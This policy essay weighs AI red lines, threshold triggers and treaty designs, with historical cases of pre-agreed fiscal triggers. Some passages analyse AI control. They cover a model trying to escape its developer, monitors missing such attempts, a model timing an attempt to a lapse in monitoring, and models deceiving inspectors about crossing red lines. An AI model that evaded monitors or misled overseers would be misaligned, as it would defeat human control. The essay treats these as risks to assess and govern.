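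METR now has this difficulty with much harder tasks. On 20 November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tests, and the times people need for its newer, longer tasks are mostly estimates. Work without a checkable answer is even harder to score. The scores are therefore least certain for the most capable models, which are the ones a threshold is mainly meant to deal with.

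### A hypothetical test of 1,000 models

Even a test that works well can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a government tests 1,000 models, 20 of which are past a dangerous line. The test catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the line | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not past the line | 49 | 931 | 980 |
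| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 alarms (28%) are real. The test flags a small share of the harmless models, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the alarms. One dangerous model also passes the test.

If every alarm led to an automatic shutdown, the government would stop 49 harmless models to stop 19 dangerous ones. The policy would still be worthwhile if stopping a dangerous model prevented, on average, more than about 2.6 times the damage caused by stopping a harmless one. This condition is easy to meet for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but much harder for one that might assist with ordinary fraud and also runs a hospital's booking system. The companies behind the 49 harmless models would have a good case for abolishing the test, and after a few dozen mistaken shutdowns many voters would agree.

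A milder first response keeps most of the benefit. The government could delay the release of a flagged model, or switch off only the capability in question, while a different team tested the model again. If the second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 18 of the 19 dangerous models would fail again, along with two or three of the 49 harmless ones. About 88% of the models that failed twice would then be dangerous, which is a much stronger basis for a shutdown. But clearing every model that passed the second test would miss one more dangerous model, for a total of two out of the original 20. The gain would also be smaller if both tests shared a flaw, such as questions that appeared in the models' training data.

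A government could use perplexity or compute earlier in the process, to decide which models need the test. Suppose a threshold narrowed the 1,000 models to 100 and all 20 dangerous ones were among them. The test would raise 23 alarms, and 19 would be real. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 shows the risk that the more capable model could be among the 900 that nobody tested. A government could reduce that risk by testing every model that exceeded the threshold on any one of several measures, and a random sample of the rest.

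A temporary hold needs a deadline. If it lasts until officials prove that the model is dangerous, it may never end, because the evidence is often ambiguous. But if it expires automatically after 30 days, the developer has an incentive to delay the second test. A better rule would end the hold as soon as the model passes the second test, and turn it into a suspension on day 30 if the developer has not allowed the test to finish.

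## International red lines and treaties that take effect at a threshold

A government that pauses a model can bind only the companies and data centres under its jurisdiction, so a developer in another country can carry on with a similar one. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, urges governments to agree internationally on what no AI system may do. It asks them to have these red lines agreed and in operation by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

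Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as leading Chinese scientists and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Some signatories have since proposed specific limits. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested the cap on perplexity, and Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron tabled the revised British shutdown clause.

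### Lines without a fixed list

The organisers give examples of possible red lines but endorse none of them, because they want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions. This probably made the statement easier to sign, since someone worried about autonomous weapons did not have to take a position on self-improving AI. But it also left governments to draft the lines, agree on them and set up enforcement in only 15 months. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991.

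Chinese and Western scientists had already drawn up a more definite list of five red lines in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. The table compares their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with the campaign's examples.

| Subject | Global Call's examples | Beijing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication and self-improvement | No systems capable of it without explicit human authorisation | No system able to do it without explicit human approval and assistance |
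| Weapons of mass destruction | No deployment of systems that facilitate their development | No system that substantially increases anyone's ability to design them |
| Cyberattacks | No uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | No system able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm |
| Shutdown | No system that people cannot terminate at once if they lose control of it | No separate line |
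| Power seeking | No separate line | No actions that unduly increase a system's power and influence |
| Deceiving developers or regulators | No separate line | No system able to mislead them consistently about whether it may cross the other lines |
| What people do with AI | Limits on nuclear launch decisions, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation, harm to children and mass persuasion | Not covered, apart from weapons |

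Most of the Beijing lines prohibit an ability, so they are capability triggers, and someone has to test for that ability. The line on power seeking prohibits actions, but an inspector would have to judge which increases in influence are "undue". A system that crossed the line on deception would have convinced its inspectors that it was safe, so they would probably learn of the violation only from later events.

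Some systems have probably already crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks. The line prohibits the ability to cause "serious" losses, and agents that can break into a company by themselves could plausibly cause them, though it is debatable whether the Hugging Face breach in July did. The statement led to no penalty because its signatories were scientists and it bound no government.

### Could an inspector tell?

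The red line on self-replication does not specify whether an inspector should test the model alone or together with the security around it. To copy itself, a model needs access to its own weights, a computer to put them on and the skill to start the copy. An inspector could give an agent all the access it needs in an isolated environment and see whether it gets a second copy running. A good coding agent might well succeed, since the task is largely moving files and configuring software. The company would reply that its model has no access to its weights in normal use, and both sides could be right.

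The company cannot use that defence for an open-weight model, because an agent that can download a large file and install software can probably copy itself. Read literally, the Beijing line might prohibit most capable open-weight agents, which is surely more than some of its supporters intended.

The exception for human approval causes further disputes. A programmer might tell an agent to keep a website running overnight, and the agent might start 20 more copies of itself when traffic rises. The programmer approved the goal without explicitly approving the copies. The Beijing statement also covers creating a new system with similar or greater abilities, so the same dispute arises when a company gives its agents a general instruction to improve the next model.

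An inspector could determine with much more confidence the narrower question of whether the model is running on a machine that is not on the developer's approved list, and whether a named person authorised the transfer. Access logs and a digital fingerprint of the weight files would settle most cases. But this trigger takes effect only after an incident, and by the time the inspector finds the copy, it may have spread to machines that nobody can search. A treaty could require stronger security once a model is able to copy itself, and reserve an emergency order for an actual unauthorised copy.

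Impersonating a human is easier to check. The campaign's example prohibits AI systems that deceive users into believing they are dealing with a person and don't disclose that they are AI. An inspector can open a conversation with a company's chatbot, look for a notice that it is AI, and ask whether it is human. The chatbot has crossed the red line if there is no notice and it claims to be a person.

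Some cases are harder, such as when a company puts the notice in terms of service that few people read, or a user asks the chatbot to play a dead relative. The red line would probably not cover the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, because the police were not the model's users. Drafters could avoid most arguments by requiring a notice in the first message and a truthful answer whenever a person asks, except in a role play the person requested.

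Even with this wording, inspectors would mainly catch companies that operate openly. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own machines to defraud pensioners will not register with an inspector. Since a missing notice is usually a minor offence, the agreed response should be a fine or a correction, with heavier penalties for organised fraud.

### What governments have done since the call

Governments had accepted a few red lines before the campaign began. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but neither this agreement nor the UNESCO recommendation created inspections or penalties.

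The organisers hoped that governments would endorse initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026, perhaps by turning the thresholds that companies had promised in Seoul into shared ones. Under their plan, a UN meeting in Geneva would define a fuller set in July, and by the end of the year either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. Even if every step had succeeded, governments would only have been starting to negotiate at the end of 2026, when the campaign wanted enforcement to be in place.

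By its own account, the campaign held six workshops in five countries in its first months and had contact with diplomats from more than twenty. The same six dangers came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The account mentions a meeting in Delhi during the Indian summit but no endorsement by governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) reports that the UN convened its 193 members in Geneva on 6 July for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

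Interest rose sharply in September, after the summer's incidents. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, made the call on 7 September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the annual General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. On 23 September France chaired the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

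The United States is the main opponent. Two days after the campaign began in 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). At the 2026 Council meeting, he again warned against letting dialogue drift towards global governance. President Trump told the General Assembly the same week that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that it would encourage the technology, "not rein it in" (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

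CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* gives two reasons for this position besides the wish to keep America's lead. The administration doubts that AI poses existential risks, and Kratsios has called the concern an "ideological fixation". It also wants to counter Chinese influence in international organisations. A conditional red line might persuade officials who doubt the danger, but it would not remove the objection to letting an international body judge American companies.

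China has taken the opposite public position. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). But supporting a consensus in general is easy, and it does not show that the Chinese government would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory.

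The US and Chinese governments have been more willing to deal with each other directly. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that, at their summit in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. The White House calls the November meeting the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers the name "super intelligence" for AI in general (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Any future treaty will need to define "super intelligence" carefully.

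The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue, planned for Shenzhen, would cover methods of testing models and a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). As of 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

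The channel could shorten the reporting delay between the two countries if they agreed on when to use it. If the trigger is a "serious incident", the country whose company is at fault decides what counts as serious, and it may stay silent to avoid embarrassment. A duty to warn within a day whenever one country's AI agent enters a computer system in the other without permission would be much harder to evade.

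No general agreement on red lines is in sight weeks before the campaign's deadline. On 24 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). Taking the full year would miss the deadline by almost 11 months. He wants common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods of verifying risks and independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)), but governments would still have to choose the red lines.

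### A treaty that supervises first and stops later

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would not need to settle every red line in advance because it would delegate the hardest judgments to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models.

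The treaty would have two triggers, one measured and one judged. A model would come under supervision once its training exceeded a set amount of computation. Public institutes would then examine it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management. If the institutes judged that the model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. Ideally the treaty would also cover military models, which most national laws leave out.

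Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set and revise the computing threshold. The proposals they reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. All are below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26, and the lower figures now look more realistic, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26. But a threshold of 10^21 would cover more harmless models than the institutes could examine closely.

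The treaty has no rule for what happens if the institutes disagree. Another study cited in the review found that an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country. American and Chinese institutes would then each judge their own country's models, and each government would have to trust the other's findings. At the time, China did not have an official national institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work. Letting any member demand a second examination by a mixed team would reduce this problem, but it would reveal company secrets to foreigners.

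The institutes make the finding, but each state is responsible for enforcing a pause on the companies in its territory. A government that believed its leading company was months from an important breakthrough would have a strong reason to question the finding or delay ordering a pause. Scholefield and colleagues concede that getting a treaty at all may require people to see the risk differently, and that the public may respond only to actual harm. They therefore want governments to start collecting incident reports immediately.

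### Demonstrating a risk of 0.002%

The institutes would need a standard for "unacceptable". Elsewhere, Scholefield and Barten's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, has suggested that a developer should show that the chance of losing control of its model is below 0.002% a year. It compared this with the level of safety that society accepts for nuclear reactors. The treaty paper cites an American goal of less than 0.01% a year for damage to a reactor's core, a limit five times as high.

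Observation alone could hardly ever show that a model meets the 0.002% limit. Let *p* be the yearly chance of losing control of one system, and suppose that each year of operation is an independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* system-years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.00002, a developer needs enough failure-free operation that a system with a risk of 0.00002 would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so well:

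(1 − 0.00002)^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99998 ≈ 149,800

The developer would therefore need 150,000 system-years without a loss of control, for example by running 150,000 systems for a year. One failure would raise the requirement to about 237,000 system-years. Under the more lenient reactor figure, about 30,000 system-years without a failure would be enough.

Even if a company ran 1,000 copies of a model for 30 days and saw no failure, it would have only 82 system-years of evidence. This would show, with the same confidence, only that the risk was below about 3.6% a year, which is 1,800 times the limit.

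Even 150,000 system-years of ordinary use might not count as evidence that a system is safe. A company with a million customers could collect them in weeks, but all the copies share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. If the model would misbehave only when it gained access to a power grid, years of writing emails would not reveal that. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but companies replace their models every few months.

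A limit for each model also lets the total risk grow with the number of models. With 1,000 covered models, each exactly at 0.002%, the chance of losing control of at least one within a year would be about 2%. A per-reactor limit makes more sense because a reactor accident mostly harms one region. If losing control of a single model could endanger everyone, the treaty should limit the total risk and tighten the limit for each model as the number of models grows.

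Nuclear engineers can estimate a reactor's risk without waiting for meltdowns, by breaking an accident into steps and estimating the probability of each. An AI developer could try the same approach. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a model attempts to escape its developer's control, a 2% chance that the monitors miss the attempt, and a 10% chance that staff cannot stop it afterwards. Multiplying these gives a 0.002% chance of a successful escape each year. Each of the three figures takes far less evidence to estimate than the combined one. If the monitors caught all of about 150 planted attempts, the developer could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 2% of attempts of that kind.

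Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. A capable model might wait for a lapse in monitoring, like the one Anthropic disclosed in August. If every attempt happened during such a lapse, the monitors would miss all of them and the total risk would rise to 0.1%, fifty times the limit. Testers would have to measure how monitors perform against a model that is trying to evade them, which is much harder than planting violations at random.

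A developer could present such estimates in a *safety case*, a structured argument that identifies the hazards and gives evidence that the risk is below the regulator's limit. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues expect early safety cases to show that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability, and later ones to use mathematical models or formal proofs. A proof that an AI system's software cannot open an outside connection would be valuable, but it would not cover what an employee might do in response to the model's output.

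The institutes could also inspect how the developer responds to warnings, as international nuclear inspectors do when they interview a plant's staff. They would learn a lot about the third number in the calculation from OpenAI's decision to let testing continue before the Hugging Face breach. They still could not calculate a percentage to three decimal places from all this evidence.

The treaty therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. If developers had to prove that a model's risk was below 0.002%, hardly any advanced model would pass, and the conditional treaty would amount to a ban above the computing threshold. If the institutes had to prove that the risk was higher, they could rarely stop anything. Under a more workable rule, the developer would have to make a detailed case that the model is safe, and the institutes could order a pause whenever they found a serious gap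 in it. The institutes could then use 0.002% as a goal to guide their judgment.

### A month to decide

In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes a trigger that would force governments to negotiate. He thinks AI may soon accelerate technological progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and leave governments only months to deal with the results. Under his plan, the United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the acceleration begins. During that month, it would host a convention to draft treaties on AI and whatever new problems AI creates.

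Experts would agree beforehand on technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators that suggest when the moment has come. A panel would make the final decision, using these measures only as guidance. Forethought, the research organisation that published the note as unfinished work, says the trigger should come before AI is seriously dangerous and before one country has become far more powerful than the rest, but late enough that politicians can see what is happening. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, though the US government would probably still have the final say.

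Because AI improves gradually, leaders can always put off a decision until the next model. The plan addresses this difficulty well, since a formal announcement would give them and the public a date to act on. A one-month pause would also delay progress only briefly. At METR's recent pace, the time horizon would otherwise grow by about 21% in that month. MacAskill adds that negotiators could use much better AI assistance than they have today, although they would be taking advice from the kind of system whose reliability was in question.

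Whether the United States would keep the promise depends largely on how far ahead it is. MacAskill assumes the leading country will be more than a month ahead and so will not lose its position. He accepts that a lead of only a few months might make the pause too great a sacrifice. An American government might also expect to gain far more from pressing ahead than from any agreement. MacAskill replies that a pause would lower the risk of theft, sabotage or a military strike by rivals, and that political leaders may fear an upheaval that could remove them from power.

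The expert panel would face an argument immediately, because METR already thinks that Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Some panel members might conclude that the moment had passed, while others would want to see a change in economic growth first. A reader of the proposal worried that a benchmark might trigger the pause when no explosion was under way, or that governments might neglect gradual dangers while waiting for an explosion that never came.

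A month would also be far too short to build a system for checking whether China had stopped, so inspectors would need lists of data centres and agreed methods before the pause began. MacAskill expects that scheduling a convention would encourage people to do much of the drafting beforehand, as often happens before a country adopts a new constitution. That is plausible, but the convention's success would then depend mostly on work done in the years when leaders had no deadline. Congress could make the promise firmer by passing a law that requires the pause once the panel makes its finding, so that a President could not simply ignore it.

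### A prohibition that applies from the first day

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to everyone's life, opposes waiting for a trigger. Its draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would immediately ban the development of superintelligence and activities that could lead to it. MIRI wants the ban now because nobody knows how much further progress would produce a superintelligence, and it doubts that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, set out a similar proposal in November 2025 that would preserve access to current AI applications.

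| Amount of computation | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report to a new international agency beforehand, which can refuse, monitor or pause the training |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, unless the agency grants a special exception |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Prohibited, with the same possible exception |

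The limit of 10^24 is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and a tenth of the EU's. It would stop training of new models at today's frontier. The draft would also ban or control research that makes AI training more efficient, since better methods would let people build the same system with less computation. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, because inspectors might interview researchers and track where they work.

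MIRI's draft allows faster decisions than most laws do. If a delay would create a security risk, the agency's director can change the computing limits immediately for 30 days. If the 15-member council can't reach a consensus within 24 hours on whether to keep a change, it votes by simple majority. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. These provisions would remove most of the delay in making decisions, but they would also be among the hardest for the United States or China to accept.

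A ban does not depend on officials recognising the decisive moment, but it requires governments to give up the benefits of more advanced AI before they have seen convincing evidence of the danger. A conditional treaty requires sceptics to give up less, but it does little to reassure people who expect superintelligence within a few years, because the institutes might detect the danger only after a model has escaped control.

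A conditional treaty would need much of the same monitoring from the start as one that takes effect immediately, because states cannot wait until the trigger is met to start looking for hidden data centres. MIRI's team is working on intermediate proposals for governments that want to keep the option of stopping later, although it does not recommend waiting.

### Chips in exchange for a ban

Under a narrower proposal, the United States would ease its export controls on its best AI chips if China banned recursive self-improvement. China would gain computing power that it wants now, and the United States would reduce the risk that a Chinese laboratory sets off a rapid acceleration it cannot control.

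Linking a promise to trade could make it easier to keep. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that international treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. The United States could sell the chips in instalments and stop if China broke the ban. It could also restore the old controls automatically, much as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for sanctions to return. But chips that had already arrived would keep working, and China could use them for the research it had promised to avoid. Renting China access to computers outside its borders would be safer for the United States, which could cut off access within hours, but that risk would make the offer less attractive to China.

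The two governments would also need a definition, and California's phrase "without human input" would be as easy to evade in a treaty as in a state law. A limit on how long agents may work before a person reviews the results would be harder to evade, but foreign inspectors would need access to a laboratory's internal records to check it. China would almost certainly demand the same limit for American companies, which already use AI heavily in their own research.

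The US government does not appear ready for this trade. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls were not part of the talks when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in September. American critics could also reasonably object that the extra chips would make Chinese AI stronger in every other respect, including for military use.

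### What inspectors can see

Verification is easiest for physical objects. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible source of evidence, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections. They rank mechanisms built into the chips last because these need more research and older chips would have to be modified or withdrawn. Customs records can show that 20,000 chips entered a country, and an infrared image can reveal a building that gives off a lot of heat. Neither shows whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

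MIRI's draft treaty is meant to fill that gap. Every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Inspectors could then measure power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared computation to see whether they get the same result. They could demand access to a suspected hidden site within 24 hours if a majority of the council agreed. Employees who reported violations would receive protection and, if necessary, asylum. Their reports may be the best way to discover a secret project.

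The 16-chip limit is based on how long that many chips would take to reach 10^24 operations. Each H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses, so 16 of them would need two years at full speed. Real training runs waste much of a chip's capacity, and at 40% of full speed the 16 chips would need five years. But at that slower speed, the same cluster could reach the draft's 10^23 limit on further training in about six months, without any inspector knowing it existed.

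A lower computing threshold is also harder to verify. Training a model with 10^26 operations in six months takes about 16,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed, which need a large building and a lot of electricity. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 160, which fit in an ordinary server room. As training methods improve, the treaty would have to lower its threshold, and inspectors would have to search for smaller sites.

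Red lines based on abilities create a different difficulty because inspectors need access to the model itself. They cannot tell from outside a building whether a model can replicate itself or help build a weapon. Even METR's unusually good access to Anthropic left important questions open, and a government would be far more reluctant to give foreign officials such access to a military model. Treaties will therefore probably use computation to identify which models need testing.

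### States that stay outside

Any agreement loses much of its value if a leading AI country refuses to join. The campaign's organisers point out that determined groups of smaller countries produced the 1997 treaty banning landmines without the largest military powers. That precedent is less relevant to loss of control of AI. A country that gives up landmines removes its own mines whatever others do, but a country that joins an AI agreement is still exposed if an American or Chinese company loses control of a system.

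Smaller countries could still put pressure on companies that want to sell to them. IDAIS proposed that access to global markets should depend on whether a country's rules meet common standards, as judged by an international audit. Another plan in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the EU, Britain, India and Japan did this together, a developer that ignored the rules would risk losing a large part of its revenue. The threat would be weaker against a military laboratory, which has no customers. Members would also suffer if their hospitals and banks already relied on the prohibited models.

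MIRI's draft treaty goes much further. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. A country would have to give a year's notice before withdrawing, and either surrender its large chip clusters or make them unusable. If any state, member or not, appeared to be building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres.

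The draft justifies such strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model is an attack. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but that promise would not bind states outside the treaty. A strike on a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. A government that doubted the evidence or feared retaliation would have good reason to keep negotiating after its own deadline had passed.

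## What governments did when other pre-agreed triggers came due

Outside AI, governments have often promised a particular response to a particular event and then seen the event happen. They kept some of these promises and broke others. Two cases about budget deficits and two about weapons help explain why.

### Why governments break promises they meant to keep

A government can break a sincere promise even if it has learned nothing new and its goals have not changed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen when a plan is *time inconsistent*, meaning that it is the best plan at the outset but stops being the best choice once people have acted on their expectations about it.

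One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not pay for levees there. Suppose, with invented figures, that building on the plain is worth $30 million more to households than building elsewhere. Households first decide whether to build on the plain, and the government then decides whether to spend $60 million on levees. If there are houses on the plain and no levees, floods will do $100 million of damage to the houses.

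| Households | Government | Households' gain or loss | Taxpayers' gain or loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | No levees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Levees | +30 | −60 | −30 |
| Build | No levees | −70 | 0 | −70 |

At the first date, the best policy is to promise never to build levees. If households believe the promise, they stay away and nobody loses anything. But once the houses exist, society loses $70 million if the government keeps its promise and $30 million if it builds the levees, so a government that wants to minimize the total loss builds them. Households can foresee this, so they build houses despite the promise.

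Kydland and Prescott point out that the government considers the whole future at the second date, so it is not being short-sighted. But nothing makes it count how people's expectation that it would give in affected the earlier decision to build. A law against building on the plain would avoid the loss because the government would never face the second decision.

A shutdown order for AI could have the same problem. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model running would cost the public 30. Shutting it down would cost its business customers 50 if they had no backup system, but only 10 if they had bought one for 5. If the customers buy backups, the government shuts the model down and the total cost is 15. If they don't, the government leaves it running, because 50 is more than 30. The public then bears the 30 and the customers pay nothing, so customers who expect this have little reason to buy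 backups. The equivalent of the building ban would be a rule requiring hospitals and banks to have a backup before they connect a model to anything essential.

### What one legislature can leave to the next

Anthropic could rewrite its pledge to pause because nobody outside the company had to agree, and a legislature has much the same freedom over its own laws. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that an act limiting the power of later parliaments does not bind them. He quoted Cicero's explanation that repealing a law also repeals any clause in it that forbids repeal (Anthony Sanders, *State Con Law Case of the Week*, 2021).

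The rule still applies in Britain, where no Parliament can pass a law that a future one cannot change, according to *Parliament's authority* (UK Parliament). *Constitutional entrenchment* (Institute for Government, 2023) explains that all British acts have the same rank, so a later majority can change even a provision of constitutional importance. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) argues against the rule but acknowledges that the US Supreme Court treats it as an axiom.

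Sanders calls the rule "mostly correct", but governments can partly get around it. A constitution can bind a legislature, though few countries would put a threshold for AI models into one. A contract can make breaking a promise expensive. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings institutions after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them.

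Legislators can also choose the *default*, meaning what happens if nobody acts after the condition is met. If the response begins automatically, opponents need a majority to stop it, and in the United States they usually need the President's signature too. If the response requires a new vote, opponents only have to block it. Blocking a measure is usually easier than passing one. Governor Newsom, for example, stopped California's SB 1047 alone by vetoing it.

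### American deficit targets and automatic cuts

On 12 December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a maximum federal deficit for each fiscal year from 1986 to 1991. The limit started at $171.9 billion and fell to zero. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by more than a set margin, automatic spending cuts would follow.

The US Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) describes the procedure. The President's budget office and its counterpart in Congress each estimated the coming year's deficit and worked out the necessary cuts, programme by programme. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reviewed their figures and reported his own conclusions. The President then had to order exactly the cuts in that report, half of them from defence. They took effect unless Congress found other savings in time.

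Representative Mike Synar, who had voted against the act, sued within hours of the signing. A union of federal employees also sued, because its members stood to lose a scheduled increase in their benefits. On 7 July 1986 the Court ruled that the Comptroller General could not hold this power, because deciding on the cuts meant carrying out a law, and Congress may not give that job to an officer whose removal only Congress can initiate. The lower court had found nothing wrong with the breadth of the power itself, so Congress's only mistake was giving it to the wrong official.

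Congress had foreseen the challenge and included a fallback. Under it, the two budget offices reported to a special committee of Congress, which had five days to put their figures into a resolution. The cuts then went ahead only if both houses passed the resolution and the President signed it. **The ruling therefore reversed the default**, because the cuts had previously gone ahead unless Congress voted to stop them.

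After the ruling, Congress voted to keep the $11.7 billion of cuts that had taken effect in March 1986, but it did not use the fallback to make new ones. In 1987 it restored the automatic trigger by giving the decision to the President's budget office, but it also raised the deficit targets and postponed the balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. In 1990, when the formula would have cut many programmes by about a third, Congress replaced the targets with limits on spending and a rule that new tax cuts or benefits had to be offset by savings or revenue elsewhere. In 1991, the year the original act had promised a balanced budget, the deficit was $269 billion.

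The design had two weaknesses apart from the choice of officer. The trigger depended on a forecast, so an optimistic forecast could avoid the cuts, and the law required nothing more if the deficit turned out larger. The required cuts also grew as Congress fell further behind the targets. By 1990 they were so severe that hardly anyone wanted them carried out, which made them easy to replace.

Congress tried again in August 2011. It gave a committee of 12 of its members until late November to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. If they failed, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013, split equally between defence and other programmes. Both parties were supposed to find the cuts so unpleasant that they would agree on something else. They did not, and after a two-month postponement President Obama ordered the cuts on 1 March 2013, taking about $85 billion from that year's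 budget.

The automatic cuts took effect this time, partly because stopping them required a law that a Republican House, a Democratic Senate and a Democratic President would all accept. Many Republicans also preferred the cuts to higher taxes. The cuts hurt federal workers and people who relied on federal programmes. The Defense Department sent more than 600,000 civilian employees home without pay for six days, and Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, cut about 57,000 places.

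Some groups got relief much sooner than others. When unpaid leave for air traffic controllers began to delay flights in April 2013, Congress passed a remedy within a week. Families who had lost Head Start places had to wait for a wider budget agreement. That December, after the automatic cuts had been at full strength for less than a year, Congress raised the spending caps for the next two years by $63 billion. Later laws raised the caps for every remaining year until they expired in 2021.

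### The European Union's deficit rules

EU governments agreed in the 1990s to keep their annual deficits below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). Germany had pressed particularly hard for penalties. The limit was clear, but exceeding it only started a procedure that required several votes, as the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004) sets out.

When the European Commission considers a country's deficit excessive, it reports this to the Council of member states' finance ministers. The Council decides whether the deficit is excessive and, if so, recommends a remedy. If the country takes no effective action, the Council can say so publicly, then give formal notice, and finally impose a fine. Each of these later steps needed two thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the country concerned. A 1997 regulation set a deadline for each step, with a fine due within ten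 months of the date governments report their deficits.

The Council found an excessive deficit in Germany on 21 January 2003 and gave it until 21 May to act. It found one in France on 3 June and gave it until 3 October. The Commission concluded that France had taken no effective action and that Germany's measures were inadequate, and asked the Council to move towards sanctions against both. On 25 November the ministers voted on each request, and none reached the required majority. They then agreed to hold the procedure "in abeyance" in return for the two governments' promises to bring their deficits below 3% by 2005.

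French and German taxpayers would have had to pay any fine during an economic slump. The ministers who had to vote for it could expect to need leniency from their colleagues one day. Only the country concerned lost its vote, so France and Germany could vote on each other's cases.

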